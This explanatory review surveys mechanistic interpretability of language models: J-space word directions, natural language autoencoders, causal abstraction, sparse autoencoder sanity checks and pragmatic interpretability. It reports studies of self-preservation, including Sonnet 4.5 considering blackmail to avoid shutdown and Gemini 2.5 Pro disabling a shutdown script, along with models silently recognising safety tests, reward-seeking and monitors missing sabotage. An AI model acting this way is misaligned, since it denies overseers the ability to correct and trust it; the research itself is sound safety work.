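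When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, a swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. A broader test applied the same swap to several questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

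A failed swap does not prove that the list was wrong, because the model may also represent the concept in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how often the lists are misleading. They report that they could not make sense of some lists, and that lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Concepts without a single-token name are also hard to find. "Prompt injection", for instance, shows up as two separate words.

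The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but has an outsized effect on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Replacing the inside part with another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the much larger outside part.

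They compare this with the theory that the brain has a global workspace, which makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several close similarities to the human workspace, discusses their limits and proposes further tests.

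The J-space leaves out much of what a model uses. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote good Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, but only naming the language depended on it. Even a perfect list of words would therefore not show which ones the model was using, and might leave out some of what it relied on. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

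### Logging what a system believes and wants

"Spider", "legs" and "eight" only name subjects, whereas the thought log that Chalmers proposes would record propositional attitudes, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain or merely supposing that it will. Chalmers calls interpreting a system in terms of these attitudes propositional interpretability. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A reader would know why the program moved its queen and could often predict what it would do next.

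A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it. If it believes that Paris is in France, it also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given time, or the most important ones. Active attitudes would be in a network's activations, and beliefs it has but isn't using would be in its weights.

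There is also no agreed theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two widely used principles. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with, which is roughly how automated labelling works. Under the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. The J-lens is closer to the use principle because its word directions are defined by their effects. Chalmers thinks correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that use often leaves several interpretations open. A good log would probably need to draw on both principles.

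Each method available when Chalmers wrote, in January 2025, did part of what was needed. Researchers could find and edit a single fact, making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and recommend flying there to see it. But the edited model still didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Probes could recover whole statements, such as that a particular square of a board held a black piece, but someone had to choose each statement in advance and know when it was true. Sparse autoencoders didn't need statements chosen in advance, but they mostly found concepts rather than whole statements.

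Natural language autoencoders come closer to a thought log because they produce whole sentences that nobody chose beforehand. They are less reliable about attitudes, such as beliefs. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions also said that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, turned the change into a vector and added it to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which they took as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since either would respond to the same change. The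 experiment gives good evidence about what the state is about and what it does, but not about whether it is a belief.

Chalmers expects some people to object that AI systems have no beliefs or desires. The proposal doesn't depend on settling this, because a log of states that work like beliefs and goals would help people predict a system whether or not it had a mind.

### Communication or interpretation

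When a verbalizer writes that the user seems to be Russian, the model under study is not telling anyone this in Grice's sense. It computed the activation to predict the next token, and researchers copied that activation into the verbalizer, a separate model. Similarly, when a radiologist reports a fracture from an X-ray, the radiologist, not the bone, tells the doctor about it. A more accurate verbalizer would describe the activations better, but the model still would not be using them to communicate.

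Translating activations into words makes them more readable. The J-lens does this with a fixed code that researchers work out once for each model and can then apply to any text, although it covers only part of the activations and gives no grammar. A verbalizer supplies the grammar, but nobody can look up its code in a table or trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The verbalizer is also a language model of the same size as the one under study, so anyone who relies on it has a second model they don't fully understand.

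An opaque interpreter can still be useful if people can check its work. Most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because it agrees with other thermometers. Verbalizers are usually checked by rebuilding the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is the wrong check, because the description only has to contain enough information to identify the activation. Suppose a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing a gentle way to give bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of apologetic words alone. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, might barely change the score.

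Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the truth of a description affects how well the reconstructor works. Deleting true claims from descriptions degraded the rebuilt activations more than deleting false ones did. But the effect was noisy, and all the claims were about the text the model had read. The objection is about claims describing what the model was doing with that text, so this evidence doesn't answer it.

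Researchers can often check those claims in other ways, as they did when they found the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld reply that the most important claims are the hardest to check, because nobody has an independent record of a model's hidden suspicions or goals. For example, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it often recognised safety tests without saying so. Such descriptions became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic. That would happen if the model had been recognising the tests, but also if the activations merely tracked the artificial style of the prompts.

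Changing the state itself gives stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. So these directions affect the model's behaviour, whatever we should call the state. The model still refused to blackmail the executive in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so its suspicion explains only part of its good behaviour.

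Another response is to make the interpreter less opaque. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions using only that text. If an answer is wrong, people can check whether the mistake was already in the text. This method scored up to 9.3 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative at recovering details. But the reconstructed text may add little for people who already have the prompt, which is the problem Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests to avoid.

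### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People may be able to learn a network's concepts without a description in words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its internals that seemed to go beyond human knowledge, and found chess positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters worked on these positions as puzzles and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four got better at solving positions of the same kinds.

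Four players is a very small sample. If each had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would have improved one time in 16. Practice with unusual positions could also have helped them, even without the concepts. Chess is a favourable subject, because a position fits on one board and AlphaZero can supply a strong move for any puzzle. Few people could have followed the lessons, since the students were among the best players in the world.

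Even so, the grandmasters had to choose moves using what they had learned. Scores for written descriptions don't test this, because a label can predict activations well without helping anyone do anything. Barez and colleagues propose comparing people's predictions with and without an explanation. By that measure, the lessons were useful if they helped the players anticipate AlphaZero's choices. A player could pass this test by recognising a type of position without being able to explain why the move works. The players also learned only a few concepts that researchers had already isolated, and AlphaZero's play in other positions could still have baffled them.

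## How to tell a true interpretation from a plausible one

The grandmasters could check what they had learned by comparing their moves with AlphaZero's. A label for a neuron or a diagram of a circuit is harder to check, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. An interpretation can sound sensible and fit every example people have looked at, and still be wrong about the network. Researchers call an interpretation faithful if it matches what the network computes, and they test this mainly by changing the network while it runs.

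### Switching parts off and swapping activations

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers switch off either the supposed circuit or everything except it. The result depends on what replaces the missing activations. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero gives later layers a value that did not occur during training, and this alone may make the model perform worse. Setting it to its average of 10 removes the information it carried but keeps the value within its usual range.

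The rest of the system may also react to an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so the region's own role looks larger than it is. In language models, the opposite error can occur when other parts make up for the loss of one (the hydra effect), so that the lost part looks less important than it was.

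A stricter test is to swap activations between inputs. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input, and lets the computation continue. In the two-neuron network, h1 is 3 on (5, 2) and 8 on (9, 1). If h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2, putting the 8 into the run on (5, 2) should change the output from 3 to 8, and it does. The looser description "active when x1 exceeds x2" would pass an ablation test but could not predict that the output would be 8.

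Swapping uses only activations that the network really produces, although it can combine them in ways that never occur naturally.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this test from single parts to a whole algorithm. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it, a simple algorithm matches a network if there is a translation between their states that holds up under interventions:

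translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after the corresponding change

In their example, a network receives four numbers, which we can take to be zeros and ones. Its first layer consists of two copies of the hidden layer of the two-neuron network. One copy compares x1 with x2, and the other compares x3 with x4. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

- A: are x1 and x2 equal?
- B: are x3 and x4 equal?
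- C: do A and B have the same answer?

The translation takes A to be "yes" when the first pair of neurons have equal activations, B to be "yes" when the second pair do, and C to be "yes" when the network's output is zero. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), A is yes, B is no and C is no. If we replace the first pair's activations with those from a run on (1, 0, 1, 1), where A is no, then A and B are both no, so the algorithm predicts that C will change to yes. The network's output does fall to zero, as predicted. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

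A step of an algorithm may not correspond to any particular neurons. Neither neuron in the two-neuron network holds the signed difference x1 − x2, but h1 − h2 always equals it. Researchers therefore often train a mapping that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates, and convert the result back into activations.

### When the mapping is too flexible

The mapping can end up carrying out the algorithm itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if mappings can be arbitrarily complex, some mapping will match almost any network to any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network gives the right answers, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some state of each layer can produce any given output. Because the activations then identify the input, the mapping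 can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter's team used sentences like the one about John and Mary to test an algorithm that identifies the order of the names and then picks one. They compared it with models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched models with random weights on 100% of swaps. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training.

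Philosophers had met this problem before. Geiger and colleagues recall an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the states of the two. Many philosophers concluded from "triviality arguments" that this was too permissive, because with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost anything would count as running almost any program.

One reply is to restrict the mappings. Linear mappings, which can only rotate or stretch the space of activations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But growing evidence suggests that networks store some information in ways that linear mappings miss, so the restriction could hide real structure. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

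Linear mappings can go wrong too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Give these two signals the following values:

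| Sentence so far | Gender signal | Number signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| The woman next to the counter | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| The man, with the sum swapped in from the woman | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the mapping treats the sum of the two signals as one variable. To raise it from −3 to 1, the swap adds 2 to each signal. The signal for grammatical number becomes positive, and the model writes "the man next to the counter are". The model appears to use gender to choose the verb, but the researcher's mapping has joined two unrelated signals. A researcher could catch this mistake by checking the model's ordinary behaviour, since without the swap it still writes "the woman is". A false feature that also fitted the ordinary behaviour would be harder to detect. Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in real models when testing verb agreement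 and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

An interpretation can also be tested on new inputs. In the 2025 experiments, the flexible mapping for sentences about two people failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. A mapping that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones. Geiger and colleagues also think that the question of which mappings to allow is best treated together with generalisation and prediction. Gao and colleagues' correct prediction about long nested lists is persuasive for the same reason.

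### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is also a useful baseline for other tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model, several versions with random weights, and a control in which every token received fresh random numbers each time it appeared. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. On their scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

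In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. One feature from a network that was random except for its trained token embeddings responded to the word "record" and scored 0.969. A feature from the trained model responded to parts of people's names, such as "Jolie" and "Dunham", and scored 0.900.

The features from random networks were mostly real, but uninteresting. A random network still gives the token "record" the same embedding every time, which leaves a trace in later layers that an autoencoder can find. The label "record" is then accurate. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models did not. The scores did not reflect this difference because they measured only how well a label predicted activations. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders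 find nothing more in trained models. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider in small models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated the two in a one-layer transformer.

Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them.

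| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training can still change the "partly random" features a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a quite different target, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the tests are easy to pass than that trained features are no better than noise.

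Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check the autoencoders' answers directly. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly found the most common features. Artificial data also allow researchers to build a "perfect oracle" from the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes one, along with deliberately damaged autoencoders. A sound benchmark should rank the oracle first and the damaged versions last.

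### A microprocessor with known workings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a system whose workings people already knew. The system was the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 main transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Kording and Lillicrap later asked the same question about neural networks.

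They first "lesioned" each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. Lesioning made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped every game for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. Those 186 belong to simple components, such as circuits that add two digits, which one game happened to depend on in a way the others did not. It would therefore be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

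The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of those shown was directly related to brightness. However, a method for finding patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings were correct, but they fell far short of what electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to control its registers and arithmetic unit.

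The lesion results show that ablating a part can reveal little about its function when the behaviour being tested is as complicated as starting a game. Each result was a true causal finding, made with complete access to the chip and no noise, but together they didn't explain how the chip works.

Engineers understand the chip in this study, so the results don't show that complex machines are beyond understanding. The study also didn't test today's interpretability methods. Jonas and Kording ran only the start of three games and did not write simpler programs for the chip. They say the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out, and that anyone who knew chips contain adders could have searched for the adders. Researchers who study neural networks can often do both, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition, but a language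 model answering a general question is more like the chip running Donkey Kong.

### From an effect to an explanation

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from findings like these to an explanation. They add a "principle 0" that applies to all five: any result depends partly on how researchers measured it. For example, a result may depend on whether they set a neuron to zero or to its average.

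1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A method that finds interpretable neurons does not prove that the behaviour is organised neuron by neuron, so researchers should also look at larger and smaller units.
2. Separate information that is present from information the model uses. The disconnected gender neuron contains information that the model never uses.
3. Separate having an effect from having a particular role. The supposed Donkey Kong transistors had an effect on the game, but their role was to do things like arithmetic.
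4. Work out how the roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and use the answer to reconsider the choice of unit.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed this. Two attention heads that back each other up would need a similar test.

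Hu and colleagues want researchers to identify a role by predicting beforehand which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave unchanged. They don't say how many of these predictions must succeed, and a single study need not address every principle. People could therefore still disagree about whether an explanation is finished, even when the published work follows this advice.

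### Several interpretations of one network

More than one interpretation can pass even strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

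They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each might be implemented. Swapping activations gave perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different places altogether. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the mapping between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique.

Méloux and colleagues found more interpretations in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to do up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Nobody can make such a count for a language model, but a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in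 its final layers.

Many of these results are less alarming than the totals suggest. Each of the 85 circuits may be able to compute XOR by itself. These findings conflict only if someone also claims that the network gets its answer from only one circuit.

Two interpretations of the same neurons can conflict, and copying a neuron's activation from one run into another sometimes shows which is right. The two-neuron network computes XOR when its inputs are zeros and ones. Its output neuron could be combining h1 and h2 with OR or with XOR. These gates differ only when both neurons are active, which never happens on ordinary inputs. If a researcher copies h1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), both neurons are active and the output is 2. If any positive output counts as "yes", the output neuron is computing OR. The difference doesn't affect the network's answers in normal use, but it would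 matter to someone who wanted to modify the network.

Other descriptions agree because they describe the same thing in more or less detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a training program. One person may say it uses stochastic gradient descent, another that it uses Adam, a version of that method, and a third may add the exact learning rate. All three are right, and knowing one makes the others easier to follow. Similarly, "h1 handles pairs in which x1 is larger" adds detail to "It computes the distance." Hu and colleagues cite evidence for similar levels in language models, where the algorithm a circuit follows can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change.

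Méloux and colleagues would not accept levels as a complete answer, because they compared only interpretations with the same purpose and level of detail. They do consider a more relaxed view, that the number of interpretations doesn't matter if each lets people predict and control the network. This view has some support from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe a moving body in different terms but make identical predictions, and having both has not made mechanics unintelligible. By de Regt's test, two descriptions of a model could both be intelligible if scientists could see the consequences of each.

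The comparison with mechanics fails when two interpretations agree only on the inputs researchers have tried, as "cat or car" and "V shape" did for Cammarata's neuron. If researchers had two such interpretations of a safety mechanism, they would not know what the model would do in the unfamiliar cases that worried them. They would need to find an input for which the interpretations predict different behavior, and run the model on it.

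## Whether understood parts add up to an understood model

Suppose researchers solved these checking problems, so that every label and circuit they published was correct. They would then have many true statements about parts of a model. In the two-neuron network, such statements are easy to combine into an understanding of the whole network. People disagree about whether anything similar could work for a large language model.

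### Reasons for optimism

Understood parts might add up to an understood model, one reason being that models reuse their parts. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needed about 205 of its roughly 10,000 pieces at each token, so an average piece is used on about one token in 49. Someone who learns what a piece does can apply that knowledge whenever the piece is used again. Parts also serve more than one purpose. In InceptionV1, some of the same detectors feed the circuits for cars and for dogs, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of a language model. If this is typical, the hundredth behaviour should take much less work to explain than the first.

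Descriptions also compress information. A neuron in a large model has thousands of incoming weights, and in many situations a label such as "Colorado" can stand in for all of them. People can then sort the labels into groups, such as places or programming terms, and look up a group's members only when they need them.

AI agents can now do some of researchers' work, such as writing and testing descriptions of neurons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts agent-run investigations among the field's real successes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on the harder job of finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This task comes closer to testing understanding of the whole model than scoring descriptions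 of neurons does, because the agent doesn't know at the start which part of the model matters. However, the agents were looking for a specific hidden flaw, and an ordinary model may not have one.

AI agents could conceivably label every part of a large model within a few years. People would then have to learn something from the labels, and they might not be able to, even if the agents can use their own notes.

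### Explanations a network may already contain

A more philosophical argument for optimism, the explanatory view hypothesis, holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The network for modular addition is a good example. It could not have got so many unfamiliar sums right by memorising answers, so it must have had a method, which Nanda and colleagues wrote down as trigonometry. If other networks are like this, a description of one can be faithful or unfaithful in a well-defined sense, because the network contains something for the description to match.

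Supporters of this view define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions: its explanations should be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation by experiment. These conditions limit what the field can explain. For example, a chatbot may give the wrong time for a train because it used an out-of-date timetable. An explanation of the network alone would not reveal this, since the fault is in another part of the system.

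The argument also depends on the principle of explanatory optimism, which is roughly that people can understand the explanations networks contain. Its supporters call it a conjecture and concede that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. The small networks support it, and so, to some extent, does the fact that four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons and clowns counts against it. A language model may have a short method for adding numbers but also hundreds of millions of facts that cannot be derived from any method. The principle is therefore more plausible for how a model processes information than for everything it knows.

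### What a percentage of understanding could measure

Researchers disagree widely about Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and complained that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular addition network and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. He also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, regards finding neurons for concepts as an early step. Cammarata accepts part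 of the criticism, and has said that some readers took the claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution.

Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they estimate different quantities. Cammarata used samples to estimate what share of neuron poles have one main function. Somebody could accept that estimate without having labelled any poles outside the samples, and a label is much less than a full account of how a neuron works. If understanding meant being able to account for individual weights, Hilton's figure would be generous, because 0.01% of GPT-3's weights is 17.5 million, and nobody has explained that many one at a time in a model of that size.

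Other units give very different answers. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a loss of 2. Guessing at random would give a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Suppose that a simple table of which token tends to follow which would reduce the loss to 5. Someone who understood only this table could say they had explained

(10.8 − 5) / (10.8 − 2) = 66%

of the model's improvement over guessing. They would know nothing about its attention or its MLPs, and could not explain how it writes a working program or follows an argument. Most of what people find impressive about the model would be in the other 34%.

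One could instead write 10,000 questions about why a model behaves as it does and count the ones researchers can answer. A score of 0.01% would then mean one answered question. The score would depend mainly on which questions were chosen. Researchers could answer far more than one if the questions were about which texts activate a given neuron, but perhaps none if they were about why the model preferred one long argument to another.

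Hilton's number is therefore best taken as a judgement that nearly all the work remains. The evidence in the earlier sections supports that judgement for the leading models, but no existing measurement could distinguish 0.01% from 1%.

### Too much to read and too many steps

Two simple calculations illustrate why correct descriptions of parts might not be enough. They are illustrations with made-up assumptions, not measurements.

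The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for one token. Describing each neuron in 15 words would take about 4.3 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 286 hours, or about seven working weeks, to read them.

The next token would reuse many of the same descriptions, which helps the optimists' case. The 286,000 neurons described for this token are 21.5% of the total, so the whole model has about 1.3 million, and a complete dictionary would have about 20 million words. That is as long as 200 substantial books, which a team could divide among its members. But the dictionary would describe each neuron separately, but not how they interact. The 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and if only one pair in a million interacted in a way that mattered, there would still be about 41,000 interactions to describe for this token.

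For the second calculation, suppose an explanation is a chain of 100 reasoning steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole explanation is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

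Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a single mistake about the method would make all 100 steps wrong, and they are all right without it, the whole explanation is as reliable as any one step. The conclusion may also be right despite a wrong step if it doesn't depend much on that step. And researchers can check the middle of a chain by intervening there, as they did with the model that linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Programmers similarly make long programs reliable by testing pieces before joining them.

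But Google DeepMind's team points out that models increasingly work over many turns, use tools and choose tokens partly at random, which makes the process to be explained much more complicated than a single prediction. The team also lists other obstacles, including features spread across several layers and self-repair (the hydra effect). Self-repair makes it particularly hard to join parts together, because the effect of removing two parts may be quite different from the sum of the effects of removing each. Models built to be interpretable avoid some of these difficulties, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to compete with the leading models.

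### "It does this here" and "it never does that"

Partial knowledge is often enough to show what a model did in a particular case. Researchers showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a separate path for the last digit of 36 + 59 by finding the path, changing it and observing what happened to the answer. They didn't need to understand everything else the model was doing, because the result already included the effects of the unexplained parts on that prompt.

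A claim that a model never does something is much harder to support, because it covers prompts nobody has tried. On those prompts, any unexplained part could produce the behaviour. Suppose someone understands h1 in the two-neuron network perfectly but has not looked at h2. They can correctly say that the output of 3 for (5, 2) comes from h1. If they also claim that the network never gives a positive output when x2 is larger than x1, they are wrong, and studying h1 further would not reveal the error.

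Ordinary testing can show that a behaviour is rare, but not that it never happens. If a behaviour doesn't occur in n randomly chosen trials, testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. After a million prompts without a failure, the rate could still be nearly three in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion requests. This limit also doesn't apply to people who try to make a model misbehave, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

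The exception is when everything a network does must pass through a step that people understand completely. For example, someone who knows only that h1 and h2 are ReLU neurons and that both output weights are positive can prove that the network never gives a negative output, whatever the four weights into the neurons are. Engineers can create a few such bottlenecks in a language model. If they delete a token from the vocabulary, the model can never output that token. But there are endless ways to phrase dangerous advice, and nobody has found a step inside a large model that all of them must pass through and that people understand completely.

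Nanda said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that the guarantees some people want from interpretability are unrealistic. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said more bluntly that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda instead proposes what he described to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as the biology of neural networks. Researchers would study worrying behaviour in real models and combine several methods, including simple probes, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe.

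Combining methods adds more confidence when they fail in different cases. Three monitors that each miss 10% of sabotage attempts will all miss the same attempt only 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but they could still miss 10% together if they all rely on the same misleading signal. Understanding the parts of a model might help by showing whether two monitors rely on the same signal.

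### Understanding for a purpose

On this view, whether a model is intelligible depends on what people want to do with it. A patient who knows that a drug thins the blood understands it well enough to mention it to a surgeon, but a chemist trying to make a safer version needs to know much more. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved toward this view, though neither presented it as a philosophical position.

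On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. It also saw new opportunities to directly study behaviour that models had begun to show, such as recognising tests and cheating to earn rewards. The team thinks artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, and wants its work to be useful by then.

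Under the new approach, researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and a "proxy task", a measurable task they can do with current models to show progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer environment when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

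The researchers had asked whether the behaviour was malicious or had a more innocent cause, and this explanation answered that question without describing any neurons. It doesn't establish that Gemini would never resist a shutdown for some other reason, and someone deciding whether to let the model run a power station would need to know more.

The team considers complete reverse engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it, like everything else, by what it allows people to do. It also accepts that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. Correctly predicting the result of an intervention also counts. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations is responsible for its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

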